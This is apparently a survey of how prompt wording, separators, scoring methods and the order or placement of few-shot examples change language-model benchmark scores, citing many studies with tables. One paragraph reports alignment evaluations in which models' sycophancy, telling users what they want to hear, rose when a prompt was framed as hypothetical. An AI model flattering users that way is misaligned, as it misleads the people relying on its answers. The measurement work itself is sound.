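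GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, had the largest spread on MMLU. It scored 78.6% when "@" separated the examples and 33.0% when "?" did. Its average over all the separators was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The score with "?" is about four standard deviations below that average and alone accounts for more than half of the variance, so most of the separators must have worked fairly well.

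A score of 33% is also only a little better than guessing among four options. GPT-4o probably misread the structure of the prompt or replied in a form that the scoring software did not expect, since a question mark is very unlikely to have removed its knowledge of law or chemistry. Telling Qwen2.5-7B which character separated the examples raised its MMLU score by 14 points, which is some evidence of misreading, at least in a smaller model. A new line, which most people would use anyway, was among the best separators.

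### The objection that scoring creates the effect

Many benchmarks use log-likelihood scoring for multiple-choice questions. The software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, such as the letters A to D, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. Other benchmarks let the model write a reply and then search it for a fixed pattern, such as "Answer: B". With either method, a change in the form of an answer can look like a change in its content.

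Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that scoring methods account for much of the sensitivity in earlier studies. One of their templates asks the model to reply "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows the instruction will begin with "I", so the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first word may be a poor indication of which option it would choose. On a reading test scored by word overlap, "Fifty years" gets only half marks when the reference answer is "50 years".

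One study tested seven models with 12 templates and compared the usual scoring with a judge model, which decides whether each reply matches the correct answer. The two methods differed most for Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

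The greater steadiness of newer models does not fully explain this. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, a contemporary of the models that Sclar and colleagues tested, scoring with the judge model reduced the standard deviation from 14 points to 2 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%. Many of the answers previously marked wrong had been correct. A judge model is not always necessary. On a set of mathematics problems, software that recognised equivalent expressions gave model rankings as stable as the judge's.

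Hua and colleagues are persuasive about the extreme gaps, but some sensitivity remains in their own results. In the table below, rank agreement is the average correlation between the rankings of the four open models under different templates. A value of 1 means the models rank in the same order under every template. For the last column, three students marked Gemma-2-9B's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark.

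| Benchmark | Rank agreement, log-likelihood | Rank agreement, judge | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the ranking of these models was still unstable with better scoring. Including the three commercial models raises agreement to 0.90, but they are so much stronger than the others that most of the order becomes easy to get right.

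Across all six benchmarks, 73% of the questions that the students checked received the same mark under every template. Hua and colleagues cite this as evidence of stability, but the other 27% were marked right under some templates and wrong under others. On ARC-Challenge, the mark changed for 7 of the 50 questions, although the overall score hardly moved because gains and losses cancelled out. The 27% overstates how often an ordinary rewording matters, since one different mark among twelve is enough for a question to be counted as changed.

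Judge models are also sensitive to how their prompts are worded. *Flaw or Artifact?* doesn't test this because it keeps the judge's instructions fixed within each benchmark. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* used five paraphrases of the judge's instructions to grade four models on a reading test. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of only 0.18, and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third. With 100 samples per task, small differences between similar models may explain some of the reordering. On the simpler task of comparing a reply with a reference answer, the judge that Hua and colleagues used agreed closely with the students.

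### What remains when scoring improves

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) lets readers compare scoring rules on the same replies. The researchers used a language model to rewrite benchmark questions by substituting synonyms or changing the grammar, for example from active to passive. They then tested 23 models, from 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, on the original and rewritten questions.

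On SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer in a passage, replacing words with synonyms lowered the share of exact matches by an average of 4.2 points. A score based on similarity of meaning fell by only 1.8 points, so some of the lost exact matches must have been acceptable answers in different words. But the 2.4-point difference does not measure how much of the drop came from bad scoring, because the similarity score gives partial credit and the two scales are not equivalent.

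Synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU by 7.7 points on average, compared with 1.6 for changes in grammar. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface vocabulary than on grammatical structure. But their rewriting also changed the answer options. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities" and "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". These are names of theories, and the new versions might well confuse a psychology student. The 7.7-point drop therefore partly reflects changes in meaning, and the 1.6-point drop is a cleaner estimate of the effect of rewording.

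This problem may also explain why larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU. Removing a technical term can lower a model's accuracy only if the model could use the term. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, about what guessing would give, and lost only 0.9 points.

The third benchmark, AMEGA, asks for free-text answers to clinical cases, which a judge model grades against medical guidelines. Synonyms lowered scores by an average of 1.25 points out of 50, and grammatical changes lowered them by 0.54. Few people would notice a difference this small in a benchmark score, but it is a poor measure of how much an individual answer changed.

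For stronger models, the most detailed evidence comes from Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*. They included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the leading models of late 2025. The models could write freely before giving a letter inside a marked answer field, so the scoring did not depend on the probability of the first token. The table shows how many points each model lost under the worst variant of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks without worked examples:

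| Model | Paraphrases | Typos, spacing and missing words | Padding around the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.7 | 9.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.9 | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 9.4 | 21.6 |

Paraphrasing lowered the scores of all these models except GPT-5 by less than a point. Typos lowered scores more, but the default setting gave every word a 50% chance of a typo, so the prompts were closer to garbled text than to ordinary typing.

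GPT-5's result is hard to interpret. Its score fell 3.7 points when Romanou and colleagues put spaces around punctuation marks, and about 4 when they added a persona or an emotional appeal. Similar losses from such different changes suggest that something else may have differed between the original run and these runs. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so their results can't separate the effect of wording from run-to-run noise. The uncertainty across benchmarks is also large, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points for GPT-5's loss from paraphrasing.

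Some of the low scores with padding seem to come from replies that the scoring software couldn't read. With worked examples in the prompt, adding five quotation marks at each end reduced Llama-3.1-8B's score from 33% to 11%. That is worse than random guessing, so many of the replies probably contained no answer option that the software could extract.

Other failures were real errors rather than products of the scoring method. When Romanou and colleagues split words in programming tasks, models copied the stray spaces into their own code and wrote lines such as "return numbe r", so the programs did not run. Qwen3-32B's success rate fell from 37% to 1% across all the word-level changes.

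Open-ended writing avoids the problem of matching a reference answer. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to invent a creature from another planet and has judge models rate how far it departs from life on Earth. Mistral Large 4 averaged 5.16 with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five rewordings. This is a large change for a recent model, but each average comes from only ten responses. Some rewordings also add content. One asks for detail and another states that the creature evolved on its planet, so some of the change may be an appropriate response to different instructions.

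Alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as dishonesty or flattery, also tend to use free text and judge models. In 2026 a small team spent five days rewording three such evaluations in 26 ways and running them on 14 models. Most effects were inconsistent, and a rewording that made one model look worse often made another look better. More capable models' scores were not reliably more stable. In the test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, nearly every model's score changed more between wordings than between repeats of the same prompt. This was less clear in the tests of honesty and persuasion.

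The most consistent result was that sycophancy rose when the prompt presented the situation as hypothetical, especially in weaker models, though this change may not preserve the prompt's meaning. The project could easily have missed a general pattern, because it had only seven base prompts and four runs of each variation, and many scores were already near the top or bottom of the scale.

### A mathematical account of the remaining sensitivity

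Better scoring removes many of the largest gaps, but a model's probabilities still change when the wording does. Liu and Chu (2026) try to explain why in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every position in the text as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The model computes the next token from the hidden state at the last position.

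Let h_0 and h_1 be the hidden states that two equivalent prompts produce at the same layer, and let P(y | h) be the probability of a particular next token y, such as the correct option letter. The rest of the network is a smooth function of h. For a small step from h_0 to h_1, one can approximate its output by a straight line, which is what mathematicians call a first-order Taylor expansion:

log P(y | h_1) − log P(y | h_0) ≈ ∇ log P(y | h_0) · (h_1 − h_0)

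The gradient, ∇ log P, records how steeply the log-probability changes in each direction. By a standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors like this is never larger than the product of their lengths. Ignoring the error in the approximation, this gives

|log P(y | h_1) − log P(y | h_0)| ≤ ‖∇ log P(y | h_0)‖ × ‖h_1 − h_0‖

The change in log-probability is at most the steepness of the function times the distance between the two hidden states. If a model mapped equivalent prompts to nearly the same hidden state, this bound would be close to zero and the wording could hardly change the log-probability.

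Liu and Chu measured both quantities in 11 models, using 12 prompt templates. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to offset this, so the bound increased. They contrast this with an image classifier, in which pictures of the same class moved closer together through much of the network. Within each family of language models, models with a higher average bound also tended to have a higher PromptSensiScore, which measures disagreement between prompts.

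They also found that typos generally moved the hidden states furthest, followed by formatting errors and then paraphrases. This fits the *Brittlebench* results, in which most models performed much better on paraphrased prompts than on prompts with typos. One likely reason is that a typo can break a familiar word into several unfamiliar tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens intact.

A high bound does not prove a large effect. If the gradient has length 0.1 and the hidden states are 20 apart, the bound is 2, which would allow the probability to change by a factor of about 7. But if the step from h_0 to h_1 is at right angles to the gradient, the predicted change is zero. The straight-line approximation is also reliable only for small steps, and a distance of 70 may be far too large.

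The distances also can't be compared directly with those from the image classifier. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1 before comparing them, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is possible only without that scaling, and it could grow partly because the hidden states get longer from layer to layer.

Some separation between the prompts may be appropriate. Several of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", while others end with the last option and contain no request for a letter. A sensible reply might begin with "B" for one template and "The" for another, so the probability of "B" as the next token should differ even if the model would choose the same option for both. Hua and colleagues found the same difficulty with log-likelihood scoring.

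As a more direct test, Liu and Chu used activation steering. They ran one prompt up to a chosen layer, replaced its hidden state with the one from an equivalent prompt, and ran the remaining layers. In Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the average difference in log-probability between the two prompts was 2.49 without steering, a factor of about 12 in probability. Steering reduced the difference to 1.66 when applied a quarter of the way through the network, 1.06 at halfway, and 0.73 at three-quarters, a factor of about 2. The difference fell in every model and at every depth they tried.

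This shows that the hidden states carry the effect of the wording, but part of the reduction comes from the method itself. Copying the second prompt's state into the first prompt's run makes the two computations more alike, and a later copy leaves fewer layers in which they can diverge. The largest model in these experiments had 4 billion parameters, and several were versions of GPT-2, from 2019. The same distances or reductions may not appear in a frontier model that reasons at length before it answers.

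## How much the order of examples changes accuracy

Paraphrasing a question may slightly change its meaning. Reordering the in-context examples largely avoids this problem because the examples themselves stay the same. In models from 2021, reordering could change accuracy by a very large amount. Later studies have mostly found smaller effects, though they also report them with different statistics.

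### Early results on GPT-2 and GPT-3

Zhao and colleagues measured the jump from 54% to 93% described earlier on the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They drew ten sets of four labelled film reviews and tested every order of each set. The software always took the more probable label, so random sampling cannot explain the gap. Much of the loss came from the model favouring one label, often the label of the last examples (recency bias).

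*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested all 24 orders of four film reviews on versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. A good order for one model could be a bad one for another. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 but 51.6%, close to guessing, with the next size down. No pattern of labels, such as alternating positive and negative, worked well across models either.

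Lu and colleagues also ranked the 24 orders by score for each model and compared the rankings. The rank correlation between the 2.7B and 175B versions of GPT-3 was only 0.05, where 1 would mean identical rankings. However, the largest model's scores on film reviews hardly varied, as the table shows. The standard deviations, in brackets, come from runs that changed both the examples and their order.

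| Task | GPT-3 2.7B | GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 78.0 (10.7) | 93.9 (0.6) |
| Film reviews (MR) | 68.0 (12.9) | 94.6 (0.7) |
| Subjective or objective sentence (Subj) | 49.1 (2.9) | 71.2 (7.3) |
| Whether one text supports another (CB) | 50.4 (0.7) | 75.1 (5.1) |

If 24 scores are nearly equal, their ranking is close to arbitrary and will not correlate with anything. The correlation of 0.05 may therefore mean only that the larger model had no strongly preferred order. The drop from 88.7% to 51.6% is better evidence that good orders fail to transfer.

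The table also shows that a larger model's accuracy can vary more with example order than a smaller model's. On the Subj task, the 2.7B model scored near chance, so no order could make it much worse. The 175B model could do the task, but not reliably, and its scores varied much more. Order seems to matter most when a model is moderately good at a task.

### Order compared with the choice of examples

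Most research on few-shot prompting has focused on which examples to include. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the order of the examples matters as much. They tested 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, along with GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5. For each dataset, they drew ten sets of examples, put each set in ten different orders, and measured accuracy on 500 test questions.

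Let a_ij be the accuracy with set i in order j, M the number of sets and P the number of orders. The two measures are

order sensitivity = (1/M) Σ_i std_j(a_ij)

selection sensitivity = (1/P) Σ_j std_i(a_ij)

The first formula takes the standard deviation across the ten orders of each set, then averages over the sets. The second takes the standard deviation across the ten sets for each order, then averages over the orders. Li and colleagues first sorted every set by label and alphabet, then applied the same rearrangement to each, so that "the same order" would have a meaning for sets with different examples.

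Averaged over all models and datasets, order sensitivity was 0.0197 and selection sensitivity was 0.0225. Both are standard deviations, of about two percentage points, so they can't be compared directly with the 39-point gap in GPT-3, which is a spread from lowest to highest accuracy. If scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 1.97 points implies an average spread of about 6 points for ten orders and about 8 for 24. The GPT-3 gap, which was already an extreme case, is therefore about five times the spread expected from Li and colleagues' average.

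Some effects were also much larger than the average. For Llama-3.1-8B, the standard deviation across orders was about 1 point on news articles, mathematics and MMLU, but 8.8 points on DBPedia, a task of sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. Within most families, larger models varied less. GPT-5 nano was slightly more sensitive to order (2.3 points) than to the choice of examples (2.0 points).

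Li and colleagues did not separate these effects from run-to-run noise. They report no repeated runs of the same order and do not give their decoding settings. One right-or-wrong answer has a variance of at most 0.25, so with 500 questions noise can produce a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points. GPT-5 nano's figures of 6.1 points on DBPedia and 3.8 on news articles are too large to be noise alone, but its figures of about 1 point on MMLU and grade-school mathematics could be.

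Noise would also make order and selection look more alike, because it adds the same amount to the variance of both. If noise had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, removing it would leave about 1.3 points for order and 1.7 for selection, so selection would matter 31% more than order instead of 14% more. A particular order may also suit one set of examples and not another, and this variation, like the prompt-question interactions described earlier, would enter both formulas. The evidence that order matters is therefore stronger than the evidence that it matters almost exactly as much as selection.

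A further experiment by Li and colleagues gives stronger evidence that the order effects are real. They tried 128 orders on 1,000 development questions, chose the best, and tested it on 500 other questions. On these new questions, the chosen order was more accurate than average in 55 of the 57 combinations of model and dataset. If the orders had differed only by noise, it would have done no better than average. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the chosen order scored 61.3%, compared with an average of 58.9%. For Llama-3.1-8B on DBPedia, it scored 63.7%, compared with an average of 32.6%.

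The chosen orders did not carry over to other tasks. An order that worked best on GSM8K averaged 14.5% on MATH, a harder set of problems, compared with 14.8% for a random order.

### Prompts with hundreds of labelled examples

In early experiments, adding examples did not make accuracy consistent across prompts. Zhao and colleagues still found high variance between prompts with 16 examples, and Lu and colleagues found that variance could even increase as they added more. Neither group could test many more examples because the models of 2021 accepted only short prompts.

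Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, tested models that could take in more than 1,000 examples, mainly on classification tasks with 6 to 151 possible labels. They shuffled the examples three times and counted how many predictions changed. On every dataset, shuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many predictions as shuffling ten.

Part of this decline probably comes from higher accuracy, which raises agreement by itself. Going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised one Llama-2 model's accuracy by an average of 37 points.

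Bertsch and colleagues also tried a deliberately bad order, grouping the examples by label. This made little difference with few examples. On Clinic-150, a set of customer requests with 151 labels, a ten-example prompt rarely repeats a label, so grouping is much like shuffling. But with 1,169 examples, grouping lowered accuracy by 25.7 points in the Llama-2 model they tested.

The two results are consistent. A random shuffle of 1,000 examples almost always gives a well-mixed prompt, and well-mixed prompts are much alike. Tests with random shuffles have practically no chance of including a fully sorted order, but a developer who exports examples from a database could easily get them sorted by category.

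Baek, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, found no effect of order at all. Using Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, they compared a random order with two others, in which the examples most similar to the question came either first or last. The average scores were:

| Task | Random | Most similar first | Most similar last |
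|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 0.310 | 0.307 | 0.309 |
| Translation | 0.553 | 0.557 | 0.552 |
| Reasoning | 0.650 | 0.641 | 0.648 |
| Classification | 0.539 | 0.534 | 0.539 |

These differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, so developers gain little from sorting examples by similarity when they use many of them. But the experiment covers only three ordering rules, and none of them groups examples by label, the order that greatly reduced accuracy in the Llama-2 model. The results are also averages over several datasets, so gains on some questions could cancel losses on others.

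### Prompts with worked solutions

In chain-of-thought prompting, examples include the steps of a solution as well as the final answer. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* that order matters more as the number of such examples grows, the opposite of what happens with simple labels. They measured the standard deviation of accuracy across five random orders of the same examples. As they added examples, the standard deviation stayed low on classification tasks but rose on reasoning tasks.

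They then repeated the measurement with a new sample of examples, and the increase was less consistent. The table gives the standard deviations in percentage points. The last column is for 128 examples in number theory and 90 in geometry.

| Model and task | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 90 or 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 |
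| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 |

Only Qwen2.5-14B shows a steady rise, and a standard deviation calculated from five scores can easily be wrong by a third. Qwen3-14B shows no rise, and its standard deviations are small enough to be run-to-run noise. With about 500 test problems and accuracy near 90%, resampling the answers could alone produce a standard deviation of up to 1.3 points. Noise cannot explain Llama's 8 points, so order had a large effect on that model, though not one that grew steadily.

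The source of the worked solutions also mattered. When Llama-3.1-8B received solutions it had written itself, the standard deviation fell to between 0.7 and 1.6 points and average accuracy rose, even though Chung and colleagues had deliberately chosen solutions with wrong final answers. They suggest that a model can more easily follow reasoning in its own style. This would also help explain why order matters less for stronger models, which can follow a wider range of solutions.

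Together, these results suggest that the effect of order shrinks when there are many well-mixed labelled examples, but may not shrink for worked solutions. Each label gives the model a small piece of evidence, and hundreds of them tend to average out. A worked solution demonstrates a method, and two methods may conflict. Solutions are also much longer, so the same number of examples covers far more text. One geometry example in these experiments was about 30 times as long as an example from a banking classification task.

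### Arranging solutions as a smooth path

Chung and colleagues think that worked examples should progress gradually, like the chapters of a textbook. They convert each example into a vector, e_i, using a model that gives similar texts similar vectors. An order of examples then becomes a path through space, and the angle by which it turns at example i is

θ_i = arccos( (e_i − e_{i−1}) · (e_{i+1} − e_i) / (‖e_i − e_{i−1}‖ ‖e_{i+1} − e_i‖) )

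The angle is 0 degrees if the path continues straight ahead and 180 degrees if it doubles back. The total curvature is the sum of these angles. In random orders, higher curvature went with lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.55. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if successive examples are unrelated, the path turns by about 120 degrees at almost every step, so random orders of 128 examples should all have nearly the same average curvature.

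Their method, Curvilinear Demonstration Selection or CDS, builds a smooth order directly. It treats the examples as cities in a travelling-salesman problem, in which one looks for a short route through all of them. The cost of going from example i to example j is

D(i, j) = δ_ij + γ_ij

where δ_ij is the distance between them and γ_ij is a rough estimate of how sharply the path would turn, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Without the distance term, the route could run in a straight line but make huge jumps. The search takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor for up to 128 examples.

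The table compares CDS with the original order. DetectiveQA consists of questions about detective novels.

| Model and task | Original, 64 examples | CDS, 64 | Original, 128 examples | CDS, 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, geometry | 75.4% | 80.8% | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.2, number theory | 88.6% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 91.9% |
| GPT-5.2, DetectiveQA | 83.8% | 85.1% | 85.7% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, geometry | 65.1% | 68.9% | 73.1% | 73.9% |
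| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 86.3% | 87.8% | 90.9% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, DetectiveQA | 70.8% | 73.4% | 72.7% | 75.3% |

CDS usually improved accuracy over the original order, but some of the gain may have come from the original order happening to be a poor one. A better test compares the smooth order with a deliberately jagged order of the same examples, which keeps neighbours close together but makes the path turn sharply. The smooth order was more accurate in all 16 comparisons, which covered two models, two mathematical tasks and four numbers of examples. This is good evidence that smoothness, or something closely related to it, improves accuracy.

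Averaged over the models and tasks, the smooth order's advantage fell from 4.1 points with 16 examples to 2.7 with 32, 2.4 with 64 and 1.8 with 128. These comparisons do not support the claim that order matters more with more examples.

### Moving the whole block of examples

Examples can also move together, keeping their internal order. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, placed a block of five examples in four different positions and tested ten open models. Two of the positions were in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions that precede the user's message. The others were in the user's message, before or after the question. Average accuracy on MMLU was:

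| Position of the examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples | 33.6% |
| Start of system prompt | 68.9% |
| End of system prompt | 69.5% |
| User's message, before the question | 68.7% |
| User's message, after the question | 45.2% |

Cobbina and Zhou found that placing examples early in the prompt worked best on average, but they advise users to test the placement instead of relying on a default. On MMLU, accuracy did not differ significantly among the three positions before the question, and it clearly fell only when the examples came after the question. The text just before the model's reply is then the answer to another question, which may make it unclear which question the model should answer.

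The score without examples is suspiciously low, only about 9 points above guessing, even though several of the models were large enough to do far better on this exam. The scoring software may have been unable to read the format of many replies, as in some of the formatting studies. Examples placed before the question show the model what format to use, so the table may partly measure how well each position conveys the format.

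The position of the examples mattered less in larger models. On a test of whether one sentence supports another, moving the examples from the user's message to the start of the system prompt changed more than 20% of predictions in the 3B version of Llama 3 and less than 10% in the 70B version. The best position also varied by model and task. On GSM8K, the 70B version improved on far more problems when the examples came after the question.

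### Evidence from models released in 2026

Very few researchers have tested example order on the frontier models of 2026. The most direct results are in an appendix to *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, in which Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) mainly study other kinds of reordering. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash the same examples in different orders and counted a flip if the answer to a question changed at least once. On GSM8K, the flip rate was between 0% and 0.5%, or at most one of the 200 questions. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, it was between 32% and 54%.

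The second result is hard to interpret. Two different programs can both be correct, and Paruchuri and colleagues suggest that example order may affect which of several equivalent programs the model produces. They also report no repeated runs of the same order for these tasks, so some of the differences may come from variation between runs. Elsewhere in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro at temperature 0 changed its answer on 20% of questions when they reordered passages of medical evidence, and on 11% when they kept the order the same. GSM8K has the opposite limitation because its problems are so easy that a frontier model has little room to change its answer.

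Smaller models have produced mixed results. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), an entry in a competition to detect defamatory German text, tested different orders of the class labels on Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and EuroLLM. The effect depended heavily on the model and was generally larger when the prompt contained equal numbers of examples from each class. In *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations* (2026), which used images, shuffling a well-chosen set of eight examples had little effect.

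Paruchuri and colleagues attribute the shortage of tests partly to developers increasingly using models without examples. They also checked model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's performance, and found no order-related flip rate in any of them. Even researchers who study examples may leave order out. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (November 2026) lists it as future work.

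Current models can still be highly sensitive to order when they have to combine many items. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 15 models lists of short texts, such as film reviews, and asked which of two labels applied to the majority. In the main experiment, each list had 2,000 texts, 1,100 with one label and 900 with the other. They used only texts that two of the models had classified correctly when given them one at a time, so the individual judgements should have been easy.

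For every model, accuracy differed by at least 40 points between the best and worst of seven arrangements. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model overall, had a gap of exactly 40. Each fixed arrangement had at most 30 prompts, so chance may have widened the gaps somewhat, but models fairly consistently did best when the majority came first. These texts are data to count rather than examples of how to do a task, so the gaps are weak evidence of the size of the effect in few-shot prompts.

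The models' written reasoning suggests that order affects accuracy because the models often stop partway through the list. Chen and colleagues read 222 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong answer, and 72% of them mainly mentioned consecutive texts from the start of the list, typically stopping within the first 200. If the 900 minority texts come first, a model that stops there has considered only texts with the minority label.

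## Why order matters inside the model, and how to correct for it

Shuffling the examples in a prompt changes the model's calculation in two ways. It changes which examples can influence which, because the causal mask lets each position use only earlier positions. It also gives the examples new position numbers through positional encoding, which supplies each token's place in the text. A model needs some information about order to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", but the same mechanisms apply to a list of film reviews whose order means nothing.

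### The mask and the position numbers

The test question comes last and can use every example, but because of the causal mask, the model's representation of each example depends on its position.

*Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary causal models with prefix models, in which every part of the input can use every other part. Each model saw ten examples in 20 random orders, and the analysis covered the questions it answered correctly by majority vote across those orders. On film reviews with five grades of sentiment, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model got 58.4% of these questions wrong under at least one order, compared with 6.7% for Flan-T5-XXL, a prefix model. The gap was narrower on MMLU, where the causal models got 18% to 25% wrong under at least one order and the prefix models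 10% to 11%.

Low accuracy doesn't explain the gap between the two groups of models. Flan-T5-XXL's 6.7% is less impressive because it was the least accurate model on the reviews, at 36%. But Flan-UL2, another prefix model, was the most accurate, at 55%, and its figure was still only 10%. The two groups also differ in training, not only in their masks, and this might explain some of the gap.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, ran a more controlled test on Qwen2.5-7B. They changed only the position numbers, restarting the count at each example, and kept the weights, text and mask the same. On a simple prediction task, the variance across orders fell by a factor of 21, while the average loss rose by about 3%. Most of the order effect on this task seems to have come from the position numbers. The same change raised the loss from 0.12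 to 0.66 on a second task, where the first example had a special role and its position therefore carried information.

Neither part of the design forces a model to be sensitive to order. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that reordering 20 examples barely changed the predictions of a causal model trained on a synthetic statistical task. A model can apparently learn to ignore order if order doesn't matter in its training data, but in ordinary text it usually does.

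A model could ignore order by sorting the examples internally before using them. Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* that a simplified causal model cannot restore a shuffled list to its original order, however many layers it has. Sorting requires moving at least one item to an earlier position, and the causal mask blocks information from moving in that direction. Without the mask, the model can restore the order with two layers.

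Two layers are also enough with the mask in place if blank "scratch" tokens follow the input, because those later positions can receive the items in their new order. Alur and colleagues conjecture that the text a reasoning model writes before answering may help in a similar way. A model could also reach stable answers without sorting by adding up the evidence from each example, since the order doesn't affect the sum.

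### Comparison with an ideal learner

Bayesian statistics gives a precise account of why order should not matter. Let θ be the unknown rule that links texts to labels. After seeing n examples, a Bayesian learner assigns each possible rule a probability

P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × Π_i P(y_i | x_i, θ)

where x_i is the text of example i and y_i its label. The product is the same whatever the order of its factors. The learner predicts a new label by averaging over the possible rules, so its prediction doesn't depend on the order either. Statisticians call data exchangeable if every order is equally probable, as with independent draws from the same source.

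Language models do not behave exactly like this. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested a related requirement, the martingale property. Suppose a learner gives a coin a 60% chance of heads, imagines the next toss using that probability, and updates its estimate. Averaged over many such tosses, the updated estimate should still be 60%. The models met this requirement over short sequences of imagined data, but their predictions drifted over longer ones.

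Chlon and colleagues accept that result and ask how much the deviation costs. Let b be the ideal prediction, q_g the model's prediction when the examples are in order g, and q̄ the average of its predictions over all the orders considered. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(b ‖ q), is the extra loss one expects from using the probabilities q when b is correct. Then

average over g of KL(b ‖ q_g) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J

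The expected loss from a single order equals the loss from the averaged prediction plus an averaging gain, J, which is never negative. For example, suppose the ideal probability of "Positive" is 0.8, and the model gives 0.9 with one order and 0.6 with the other. The losses are 0.044 and 0.092 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), which average 0.068. The averaged prediction is 0.75 and its loss is 0.007, so J is 0.061.

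This result follows from the shape of the logarithm and holds for any predictor, so it isn't specific to transformers. It guarantees that averaging over orders cannot raise the expected loss, but averaging can lower accuracy. If two orders give the right answer a probability of 0.55 and a third gives it 0.1, the average is 0.4. In a two-way choice, the averaged prediction is then wrong, even though two of the three orders were right.

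### Three biases in GPT-3

Zhao and colleagues traced much of the instability in GPT-3 to three biases. The first, majority label bias, is a tendency to repeat answers that are common in the prompt. In a test of factual recall with four examples, 50.2% of the smallest GPT-3 model's answers repeated an example answer, when only 24.7% should have.

Recency bias makes the model favour answers near the end of the prompt, sometimes even over the most common answer in the examples. After three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although half of them were positive. In the factual test, it overused the answers to the first two examples by about 8 percentage points each, the answer to the third by 14 and the answer to the fourth by 16.

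Common token bias is a model's tendency to favour words that appear often in its training data. When sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common categories, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It chose categories more often when their names were more common on the web, with a correlation of 0.67.

Only recency bias depends directly on order. The other two biases are the same for every arrangement of a given set of examples, but they affect how much recency bias lowers accuracy. If a model already leans towards "Negative", putting a negative example last can make it answer "Negative" nearly every time. In one prompt with two reviews, accuracy was 88.5% with the positive review last and 51.3% with the negative one last.

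Zhao and colleagues found that the combined effect was usually a simple shift in the probabilities. For one film-review prompt, the model was so biased towards "Positive" that it gave many negative reviews a probability above 50% for that label. The probabilities still separated good reviews from bad ones, and raising the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 68% would have given an accuracy of 94%.

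### How a small model reads labelled examples

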